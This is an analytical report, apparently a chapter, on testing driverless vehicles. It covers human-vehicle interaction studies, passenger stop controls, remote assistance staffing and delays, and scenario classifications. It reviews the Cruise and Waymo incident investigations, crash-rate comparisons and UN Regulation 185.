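| Domain | Measure in the merging study | Possible measure for a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect: how the encounter feels | Perceived safety, reported with buttons on the steering wheel | The same, with a hand-held button |
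| Perception: how the person interprets the vehicle | Questions afterwards about the other cars' behaviour | "What will the car do next?", asked when the scene freezes |
| Effort: how much work the person has to do | Time spent looking at the other car | Time spent looking at the car before and during the crossing |
| Ability: how well the vehicle manages the encounter | Collisions, and who went first | Contacts, closest approach, and who went first |

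Twenty people took part in the merging study in pairs, wearing headsets in linked driving simulators. Each drove 40 runs, half against the other participant and half against an automated car. The researchers told them they would meet only each other.

The automated car behaved much like a human driver in terms of who merged in front, although drivers joining from the slip road merged ahead of it somewhat less often. But drivers spent significantly longer looking at the automated car and tended to feel less safe at the end of the manoeuvre. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as aggressive or hard to predict. One said the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

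The drivers also adjusted to what they had noticed. Of the 13, five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, while seven became more cautious. A controller designed on the assumption that everyone responds the same way would therefore predict many of their responses wrongly. Testing with a scripted opponent would not have shown this difference.

Scarì and colleagues say that the automated car did not significantly increase the risk of collision. But 11 of the 14 collisions involved it, and 14 is too few to show that it was as safe as a human driver. They left the collisions out of the rest of the analysis because they wanted to study normal merging. Those runs would be the first to examine in a safety test, since they may show where the two sides' adjustments went wrong. The different colours may also have prompted people to look for differences, and the simulator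 had no mirrors, so looking at the other car took more effort than usual.

A similar test with pedestrians or cyclists must let a real person and a real automated vehicle react to each other without being able to collide. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a setup in which the vehicle runs on one test bench, a cyclist pedals on another, and both appear in the same virtual street. In selected manoeuvres, the vehicle followed much the same path as it had on a proving ground.

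Most signals travelled between the two benches quickly enough for the cyclist and the vehicle to respond to each other. But the pedalling power signal arrived late, probably because of the commercial bike trainer, and the delay in arm movements differed between raising and lowering the arm. Such delays matter more here than in a scripted test. If the vehicle receives the pedalling signal too late, it may interpret the delay as hesitation and go first. The tester would then blame the vehicle or the cyclist for a misunderstanding caused by the equipment.

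## Passengers and remote staff in vehicles without a driver

A passenger in a driverless taxi has agreed to the journey, unlike a pedestrian in its path, but often has less influence over the taxi than the pedestrian, who can make it brake by stepping into the road. The passenger may have no driving licence or may be blind or ill, and the taxi may have no steering wheel or pedals. For such a passenger, taking back control means ending the journey safely or reaching somebody who can help, whereas for the fallback user of a Level 3 car it means driving.

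### Driving, stopping, getting out and calling

| What the passenger wants | What the passenger can do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| To drive | Usually nothing | The ADS keeps driving |
| To stop | Press a stop control | The ADS chooses a place and brakes |
| To get out at a particular place | Change the destination or add a stop | The ADS drives there if it can |
| To get help | Call staff or the emergency services | A person answers |

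A passenger who feels sick wants to stop soon, almost anywhere safe, while one who is being followed may want to get out only at a police station. A tester needs to check each control separately, because a taxi that stops promptly may still leave a passenger on an unlit road with nobody to call.

Some robotaxis are ordinary cars with added equipment and still have a steering wheel. PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*, an account of a ride with the American operator Waymo, reports that the ride stops if anyone touches the wheel or sits in the driver's seat.

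### What European rules guarantee

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, occupants of every fully automated vehicle must be able to request a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle must then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the "safest possible place". In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must be able to leave the stationary vehicle through a door or an emergency exit.

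The rules on calling for help apply only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator. The vehicle must then have a clearly marked audio and video link, and cameras that show the cabin and the surroundings. The operator must also be able to open powered doors. A vehicle designed to work without remote staff doesn't have to meet these requirements, so a sick passenger might have only a stop button and a phone.

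These requirements do not limit how long the vehicle may take to stop. It could drive on for several minutes, and its manufacturer could argue that it was looking for the safest place. The list of events that the vehicle must record includes the start of the minimal risk manoeuvre but not the passenger's request, so an investigator may not know how long the passenger waited before the vehicle began to respond.

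The 2026 amendment did not change these rules. For self-parking cars, the European Commission added a test in which a person inside uses the car's controls to intervene. The car only has to respond as its manufacturer said it would. If the manufacturer does not allow occupants during parking, the car must not operate with a person or an animal inside.

### What a robotaxi offers

Waymo's *In-car features* says passengers can end a ride early by choosing "Pull over" in the app or under the cabin preferences on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop. A separate button connects passengers to support staff. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* adds that passengers can change the destination or add a stop in the app.

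A stop control placed among the settings for temperature and legroom is adequate for a passenger whose plans have changed, but one who can't breathe needs to find it faster. The stop-button test with 60 first-time passengers, described earlier, would measure how many find it in time.

If a ride stops unexpectedly, Waymo tells passengers to keep their seat belts on and not to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Its staff then contact them and may send a roadside team. After a collision, staff speak to them through the car's loudspeakers or by phone, according to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*.

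### How a remote request works

In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. All seven replied over the next two months, including Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries.

Motional's reply describes a typical request, in which a vehicle encounters unusual traffic controls where passengers get in and out. The vehicle comes to a safe stop and sends the remote centre information about the scene and a proposed plan. The agent, who can see through the vehicle's outside cameras but not into the cabin, approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to pass the blockage. The ADS checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it determines that the manoeuvre is safe. If remote advice doesn't solve the problem, the vehicle stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

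A Waymo vehicle may request advice even when it can confidently proceed, and it continues to make its own decisions while it waits. According to Waymo's reply, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the vehicle resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The vehicle can also delay following a suggestion or reject it. In one example, it waited because a cyclist was about to ride into the suggested path.

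All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. This is plausible when the advice would send the vehicle toward a cyclist its sensors can detect, but less so when the vehicle has requested help because it can't interpret the situation. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A check for obstacles would not catch this kind of mistake, because the path can be clear even when the advice is wrong. Testers should therefore give the vehicle wrong answers as well as unsafe paths.

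### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote driving, unlike remote assistance, a person elsewhere does some or all of the steering and braking in real time. The difference matters because a remote driver sees the road after a slight delay, and each command takes more time to reach the vehicle.

Tesla replied that its staff can take direct control as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has a tool for prompting a stopped car to leave a traffic lane at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training, as Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) also reported.

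Under the EU regulation, a remote operator may ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, as long as the ADS does the driving. Waymo's tool could meet this condition, depending on how much the ADS still controls. Tesla's direct control would not, because the regulation forbids the remote operator from driving.

### Delays and staffing

The companies gave the senator's office these figures for the time a signal takes to travel one way. They date from early 2026.

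| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | No figure |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | No figure |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | No figure |
| Zoox | No figure | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure | No figure |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 16 km/h for remote driving, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time. No comparable threshold exists for remote assistance, where a person takes much longer to respond than the signal takes to travel. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 3.5 metres during Waymo's signal delay of 250 milliseconds, but nearly 70 metres if the person takes five seconds to answer. The important test is therefore whether the vehicle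 detects changes in the scene after requesting help.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some vehicles may be out of service. About half the agents work in the Philippines, and a specialist US team handles collisions and other emergencies.

The average doesn't show how long cars would wait during a surge in requests. Suppose a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and 300 cars request help at once. If each request takes 30 seconds and every agent can handle every kind, the last cars wait two minutes before anyone looks at them. A realistic staffing test would create such a surge. Outsiders can't calculate how much spare capacity a company has, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

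Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one. Senator Edward J. Markey's office objects to this, which is reasonable if an agent has to interpret an American traffic rule. The extra tenth of a second of delay matters less. The office has announced a bill to set standards for location, delay, qualifications and reporting.

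### The Coventry classification

Companies' own records cover only the situations their vehicles have met. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2026), Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues at Coventry University therefore interviewed 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham about what a driverless shuttle due to run there might encounter. The experts came from traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling, and had three to nine years' experience at the site.

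They met in two groups for about an hour each, described incidents aloud and on sticky notes, and placed the notes on a map of the route. The first author transcribed the interviews and turned them into 105 functional scenarios. The researchers sorted these by what caused the disturbance, which could be an animal, an object, another road user or "local control". Local control means instructions from the site's staff, who may redirect traffic through car parks or suspend all transport when a member of the royal family arrives.

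The researchers also classified the challenges a vehicle would face as perception (detecting something), manoeuvre (moving safely around it) or decision (making choices such as a new route). A scenario's complexity level is the number of these challenges it combines.

| Level | Challenges | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perception only | 7 |
| 1 | Manoeuvre only | 4 |
| 1 | Decision only | 7 |
| 2 | Perception and manoeuvre | 42 |
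| 2 | Perception and decision | 15 |
| 2 | Manoeuvre and decision | 2 |
| 3 | All three | 28 |

(The paper's text gives 14 scenarios at Level 1, but only the 18 in its table bring the total to 105.)

More than four-fifths of the scenarios combine at least two challenges, which is a good reason to test remote staff on more than simple questions, such as whether an object is an empty bag. The study counted kinds of event, not how often they happen, so it doesn't show that most real requests are complex. Medojevic and colleagues acknowledge that they held single interview sessions at one unusual site and did not formally check whether further interviews would produce new scenarios.

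The classification doesn't record how long a vehicle can safely wait for remote staff to answer. In one scenario, a stag runs onto a road with a 15 mph (24 km/h) limit. A shuttle at that speed covers nearly 7 metres a second, so it has to brake before anyone could answer. In another, rolls of carpet block the road, and the shuttle can wait. Both scenarios involve perception and manoeuvre, but remote advice could help only with the carpet. A tester using the catalogue should add the safe waiting time to each scenario.

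### The French method

The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) sets out a non-binding method for including remote staff in driving scenarios. It first separates remote intervention from other control-room work. Telling a shuttle to turn off its route to avoid a hazard counts as remote intervention, but telling it to skip a stop because nobody is waiting does not. The distinction matters because French law requires remote intervention to be done by an authorised person with the right driving licence.

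The method then describes a scenario in five layers. For example, a shuttle is on a two-lane street (the infrastructure) and is due to go straight on (the nominal manoeuvre). A fallen branch blocks its lane (the hazard), so it stops and requests an operator's approval for a path around it (the response). The connection fails before the reply arrives (a hazard affecting the response). Using remote intervention to deal with one hazard can therefore introduce another.

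Each intervention also has three labels:

- when it happens, either during driving or after a stop
- who requests it, which may be the system, a passenger or the operator
- what causes it, which may be an outside road user, a technical failure, a weakness in the system's abilities or a problem inside the vehicle.

The ministry's table allows 20 combinations. It lets a passenger report a problem inside the vehicle or with someone outside, but not a weakness in the driving. The table has no obvious place for a passenger to report that the shuttle hasn't detected a cyclist, although this may be one of the most useful warnings a passenger could give.

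The ministry treats a lost connection as a serious failure requiring a safety action if it prevents remote staff from doing their job. It also describes a draft French decree on urban shuttles that sets a time limit for stopping when a passenger asks, which the EU rules lack. Outside a station, a shuttle must stop as soon as it can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, and within 30 seconds of the request. A remote operator can cancel the request before then.

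### A stop request in a tunnel without a connection

The 30-second limit is awkward in a tunnel. A passenger in a driverless taxi might press stop there just after the data connection fails, when no remote operator can ask what is wrong or cancel the request. The values below are illustrative.

| Variable | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi's speed | 30 to 80 km/h | 50 km/h |
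| Distance to the next lay-by | 100 to 1,000 m, or no lay-by | 350 m |
| Distance to the tunnel exit | 200 to 2,000 m | 600 m |
| When the connection fails | 60 s before to 10 s after the request | 5 s before |
| How long it stays off | 10 s to the rest of the test | The rest of the test |
| Gap to the car behind | 1 to 5 s | 2 s |
| Reason for the request | Illness, smoke, a threat or a mistake | Illness |
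| Control used | Screen, button or phone app | Screen |

If the taxi holds its speed and then brakes gently at 2 m/s², it reaches the lay-by and stops after about 29 seconds. It passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- Within a second, the screen and loudspeaker confirm the request and announce where the taxi will stop.
- The taxi stops fully inside the lay-by within 30 seconds, with its hazard lamps on and without braking harder than 4 m/s².
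- The passenger learns that the call to staff has failed and where to find the tunnel's emergency telephone.
- The doors away from the traffic unlock once the taxi has stopped.
- The control centre notices the lost connection within 10 seconds and sends help if the taxi does not leave the tunnel when expected.
- The taxi does not drive off while the passenger is outside, even if the connection returns.

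The last condition is stricter than the EU regulation, which lets a vehicle set off again once its own checks confirm that the reason for stopping has gone. The taxi may pass those checks while its passenger is still outside being sick.

Testers should repeat the run with the phone app, because a request from the app may need the connection that has just failed. They need ordinary participants in a stationary mock-up to find out whether people stay inside or climb out into traffic.

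Without the lay-by, the French limit would leave the taxi standing in its lane after 30 seconds, about 230 metres short of the exit, which it could have reached in another 13 seconds. The draft decree concerns urban shuttles, which may rarely meet this problem. A better pass condition would let the taxi leave the tunnel if it can do so within, for example, a minute, and let the passenger press again to stop sooner.

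### Stopping at once or driving on

An immediate stop is easiest to justify when the danger is inside the vehicle. The passenger may know about a fire or an attack before anyone else, and shouldn't have to argue with remote staff to get out. But the passenger can't easily judge the traffic behind, and stopping in a live lane endangers other people too.

Stopping can put passengers in more danger when the threat is outside the vehicle. Jalopnik reports that people have threatened and harassed passengers in driverless taxis. It also says that nearly all of a passenger's controls are indirect, and that emergency dispatchers can't send police to a moving vehicle. Waymo tells threatened passengers to call 911, but warns that the car may stay where it is until the police arrive. Staying there helps the police find the passenger but also keeps the passenger beside the person making the threat.

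Moving to a safer place can itself cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi that had hit a pedestrian dragged her along the road as it pulled over. A vehicle therefore has to detect what is around and beneath it before it moves to a better place to stop.

These events illustrate the dangers but don't establish which is most common, and the companies' replies to the senator include no figures for passengers' stop requests. On present evidence, a vehicle should always obey a passenger's request to stop. It should choose where to stop, but within a time limit that the passenger can shorten by pressing the stop button again. Threatened passengers also need a separate control that keeps the vehicle moving towards a staffed or busy place, because stopping would trap them.

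## Robotaxi incidents with pedestrians and school buses, 2023 to 2026

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road while pulling out of traffic. Pulling out of traffic after a collision can usually protect a robotaxi's passengers and the drivers behind it. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, and one hit a child near a school. Recall reports and federal investigation files describe these events in enough detail to work out which tests would have exposed the problems.

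### The Cruise car that pulled over

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), a human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, and the impact threw her onto the ground directly in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car moved right and braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and ordered the car to pull over.

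The software decided whether to stay put or pull over based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after another car has scraped the side, because the danger then comes from the traffic behind. Here the same minimal risk manoeuvre was harmful because the software had misidentified what the car hit. The car could easily have passed a test of the manoeuvre alone, since it did what its designers intended after a side collision.

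Cruise did not report why the car misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car had just braked hard and moved aside, which fits an obstacle in front better than a side impact. Checking the classification against those maneuvers might have kept the car still.

The recall covered 950 copies of the software. Cruise updated its collision detection and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The update needed to achieve at least that, but this is a weak test because a fix for one known crash may not cover the other ways a person can end up under a car.

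A fuller version of the filing, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving of a prototype would be unlikely to reveal the fault, but a large fleet with the same fault, driving two million miles a week (roughly Waymo's pace in autumn 2025), would have one of these collisions every 5 to 50 weeks. Cruise needed only about three weeks to study how the fault could recur, using old driving data and simulations. It could have done the same work before the crash if somebody had proposed the scenario.

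The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, was looking at more than the collision, which Cruise called a "singular incident". It had received two reports of Cruise crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The missing scenario might read, "Another vehicle hits a pedestrian, who lands in the automated car's path too late for the car to avoid contact." Testers would vary where the dummy ends up (ahead of the bumper, under it or between the axles) and which part of the car touches it first. The car would pass if it stopped and did not move again until someone had confirmed that nobody was underneath or caught on it, so testers would have to keep recording after the impact.

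Under this condition, some cars will block a lane after a trivial scrape because they cannot rule out a person underneath, and a driver behind may run into them. That risk is reasonable because the car can warn the traffic behind with its hazard lamps, while a person under the car has no protection if it moves.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The stop arm is a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Texas law also requires drivers to remain stopped, which Waymo's cars often failed to do.

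In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car turned briefly right to avoid the corner of the bus, then left across its front, and drove along the bus's whole left side. The car passed close to students who were getting off.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could start moving again. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. While waiting for a school bus, a car with this software could conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the road, even though staying stopped was more important.

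Waymo identified the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported no collisions from the fault.

### Whether the violations stopped

Several organisations counted the incidents, and their totals measure different things.

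| Who counted | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 citations linked to the fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| Austin school district | 19 incidents | Start of the school year to late November 2025 |
| Austin school district | 20 incidents | To 5 December 2025 |
| Atlanta public schools | 6 incidents | To 5 December 2025 |
| Austin school district | 23 incidents | To late January 2026 |

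Waymo's total is lower because it includes only citations the company had traced to this fault. The Austin district relied on cameras mounted on its buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the district's first 19 cases, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

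Five of the 19 came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so these five do not prove that it failed. Later cases are stronger evidence of failure, because the district's 20th citation came after Waymo had declared the repair complete, and the district had documented 23 incidents by late January (Education Week, 2026).

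The best-documented later case happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus. The car then sent its remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

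This failure seems to have had a different cause from the one behind the recall. The car sent a reasonable query and acted on a wrong answer, rather than determining that it was blocking the bus, so even a perfect repair of the August software would not have prevented the failure. The car also did not need an answer to stay safe, because it could have waited until the bus moved off.

Testing with real buses did not end the violations either. A school official lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The official said two or three more violations followed. Such a test can check whether the cameras recognise a stop arm, but it is poorly suited to reproducing moving traffic or a remote agent's mistake.

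In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced them. For example, if NHTSA had counted 30 incidents in the two months before the fix and 40 in the nine months of school after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by about 70%.

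NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rate, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests improvement, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation.

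### A comparison with human drivers, and a better test

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. He may be right, since five human drivers also passed the Austin bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car did. But a child stepping off a bus cannot tell which approaching cars are more likely to stop, and human driving is a low standard for a rule that allows no exceptions for busy traffic.

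The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when students travel. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email dated 24 November 2025, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. The January incident happened during those hours, so Waymo was evidently still operating in them.

Such a pause would have narrowed the operational design domain until the company had better evidence. Waymo later took that approach after 13 incidents in which its cars entered construction zones, restricting motorway driving while engineers looked for a remedy, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Such incidents also endanger road crews working on foot. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of cars that slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads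 but might not stop.

A school bus test scenario is inadequate if it ends once the car has stopped. The Atlanta and Austin cars would both have passed such a test. A better scenario continues until the bus retracts its stop arm, and includes conditions that might prompt the car to move before then. The ranges below are illustrative.

| Quantity | Logical scenario |
|---|---|
| How long the bus stays stopped | 10 s to 3 minutes |
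| Car's position | Behind the bus, oncoming, or facing it from a side road |
| Other drivers | Wait, or pass the bus illegally |
| Pressure to move | None, a public bus waiting behind, or the school bus creeping forward |
| Remote agent's answer | Right, wrong, late or none |
| Students | None visible, boarding, or hidden in front of the bus |

The car passes if it stops and waits until the red lights are off and the stop arm is in, whatever the remote agent says, and a single early departure is a failure. Waymo would need to repeat the test with every software release, because the rule about priority vehicles had not caused this problem until the August release changed the predictions it relies on.

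### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary reconstruction of the collision from video.

The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

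The girl came from the car's left, so she had crossed most of its width when it hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her.

Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed, so Waymo is currently the only source for that figure. Police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

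NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB places it in the queue. The difference affects how much caution was reasonable. A line of cars beside a school at drop-off time is a strong sign that children are about to get out, whereas a driver may see a double-parked car on any street.

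The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. The car may have kept to 15 mph inside the zone and then accelerated gently to 17, or left the zone above 15 mph. NHTSA is examining whether the car obeyed the posted limits.

### How a human driver would have done

Based on its peer-reviewed model, Waymo says a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference could greatly affect how badly a child is hurt.

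Such a comparison generally starts with the vehicle's recordings of the event. Analysts replace the automated car with a simulated driver at the same place and speed. They use a model to determine when this driver responds and how hard they brake, then calculate the speed at contact. The driver models in UN Regulation 157 serve a similar purpose for motorway traffic.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check. Suppose the car and the human driver both brake at a steady 7 m/s² from 17 mph.

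| | Waymo car | Simulated human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| Time spent braking | 0.7 s | 0.2 s |
| Distance covered while braking | 3.6 m | 1.3 m |

The Waymo car began to brake 2.3 metres earlier, a distance a car covers in 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. On these assumptions, its whole advantage comes from reacting 0.3 seconds sooner, which is plausible for a computer. But this also makes the 14 mph figure very sensitive to the driver model. The impact speed would be about 9.5 mph if the simulated driver responded 0.2 seconds sooner, and 17 mph if the driver responded 0.2 seconds later, because there would be no braking before impact. Attentive people differ by more than that, so a single number without a range is too precise.

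The choice of starting speed matters even more. The comparison has the human driver also travelling at 17 mph, so it tests how quickly a driver would react but not whether a cautious driver would have been going slower. If the girl had come into view at the same distance, the Waymo car would have stopped just short of her from 15 mph with the same reaction time and braking, because a car needs less room to stop from 15 mph than to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A human driver who passed the queue at 12 mph would also have stopped in time, unless the original comparison used a reaction time under about a third of a second.

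Waymo's claim, even if accurate, supports only the view that the car reacted well once the girl appeared. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious before that, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

The European rule for obstructed pedestrians requires a car to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. The Waymo car slowed by at least 18 km/h, so it would pass only if it hit the girl at less than about 7 km/h. Oddly, a car going faster before braking could pass even if it hit her much harder.

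A better scenario would place a queue of stopped cars beside a school, with doors opening. A child dummy would run out between two of them when the automated car is 6 metres away. The car would choose its own approach speed and pass if it stopped without touching the dummy. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop in time from 15 mph but not from 17 mph. At shorter distances, where stopping may be impossible, the car could pass if it hit the dummy at less than 10 km/h.

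After the collision, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The girl had already walked away, so moving the car was much safer than in the Cruise case. NHTSA is also investigating this response.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, and the NTSB is conducting its own. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March. Reuters mentioned the NHTSA investigation in November but reported no outcome. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records showed this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

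### Injury crashes per mile

To judge whether robotaxis injure more or fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, analysts divide the number of injury crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places, because individual incidents cannot show this. Waymo says that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. Peña's statement that they have "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes is the same claim as the 92% figure, since one-twelfth is about 8%.

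These are the company's own figures, but NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA, and were adding about two million each week.

Pedestrian injuries are rare enough that an estimated percentage reduction needs a margin of error. In an invented example, robotaxis have three crashes that injure pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have had 36. The estimated reduction is 92%, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 98%, treating the human figure as exact. The robotaxis would be clearly safer on this measure, but one more crash would lower the estimate to 89%.

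The comparison also depends on who decides that a crash caused an injury. In Santa Monica, police said that first responders had not reported any injuries, while Waymo later reported minor injuries to NHTSA. If the robotaxi figure came from company reports and the human figure from police records, the same event could count against a robotaxi but not against a human driver, which would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Where and when the cars drive can have the opposite effect, because a fleet that seldom passes schools at 8:30 a.m. will hit few schoolchildren even if it drives badly there.

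A large and consistent difference in crash rates is much better evidence of a pedestrian's overall risk than three incidents. Only a serious flaw in the counting could make an actual increase look like a 92% reduction. But a crash rate is a poor way to find particular faults. Waymo's school bus violations don't affect its crash rate, because no car hit anyone, and the Cruise collision would count as one injury crash whether or not the car had then dragged the pedestrian.

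Neither of Waymo's percentages covers cyclists separately. Cyclists need their own count, partly because a robotaxi can endanger them while parked. If a passenger opens a door into a cyclist's path, an analyst has to decide whether to attribute the crash to the passenger or to the vehicle because of where it stopped.

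## UN Regulation 185: scenario tests inside a safety case

Waymo's school bus fault arrived with a software update when the fleet was already carrying passengers, so no approval test of the earlier software could have found it. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body responsible for the motorway rules, adopted two texts in Geneva that cover an ADS from design through use on the road. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

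UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described the new UN rules as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. The rules also cover Level 3 systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

### Two texts with different legal force

UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The regulation covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

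The June vote did not bring UN Regulation 185 into force. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July opened a six-month period for objections, which ends on 30 January 2027. If more than one-fifth of the agreement's members object, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force when the period ends, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content to UN Regulation 185 but belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. The regulation does not approve or ban any vehicle. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of it. A member that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

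Countries can therefore apply the same text very differently. China is drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, including user training, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). NHTSA is updating voluntary guidance and taking comments until the end of July 2027.

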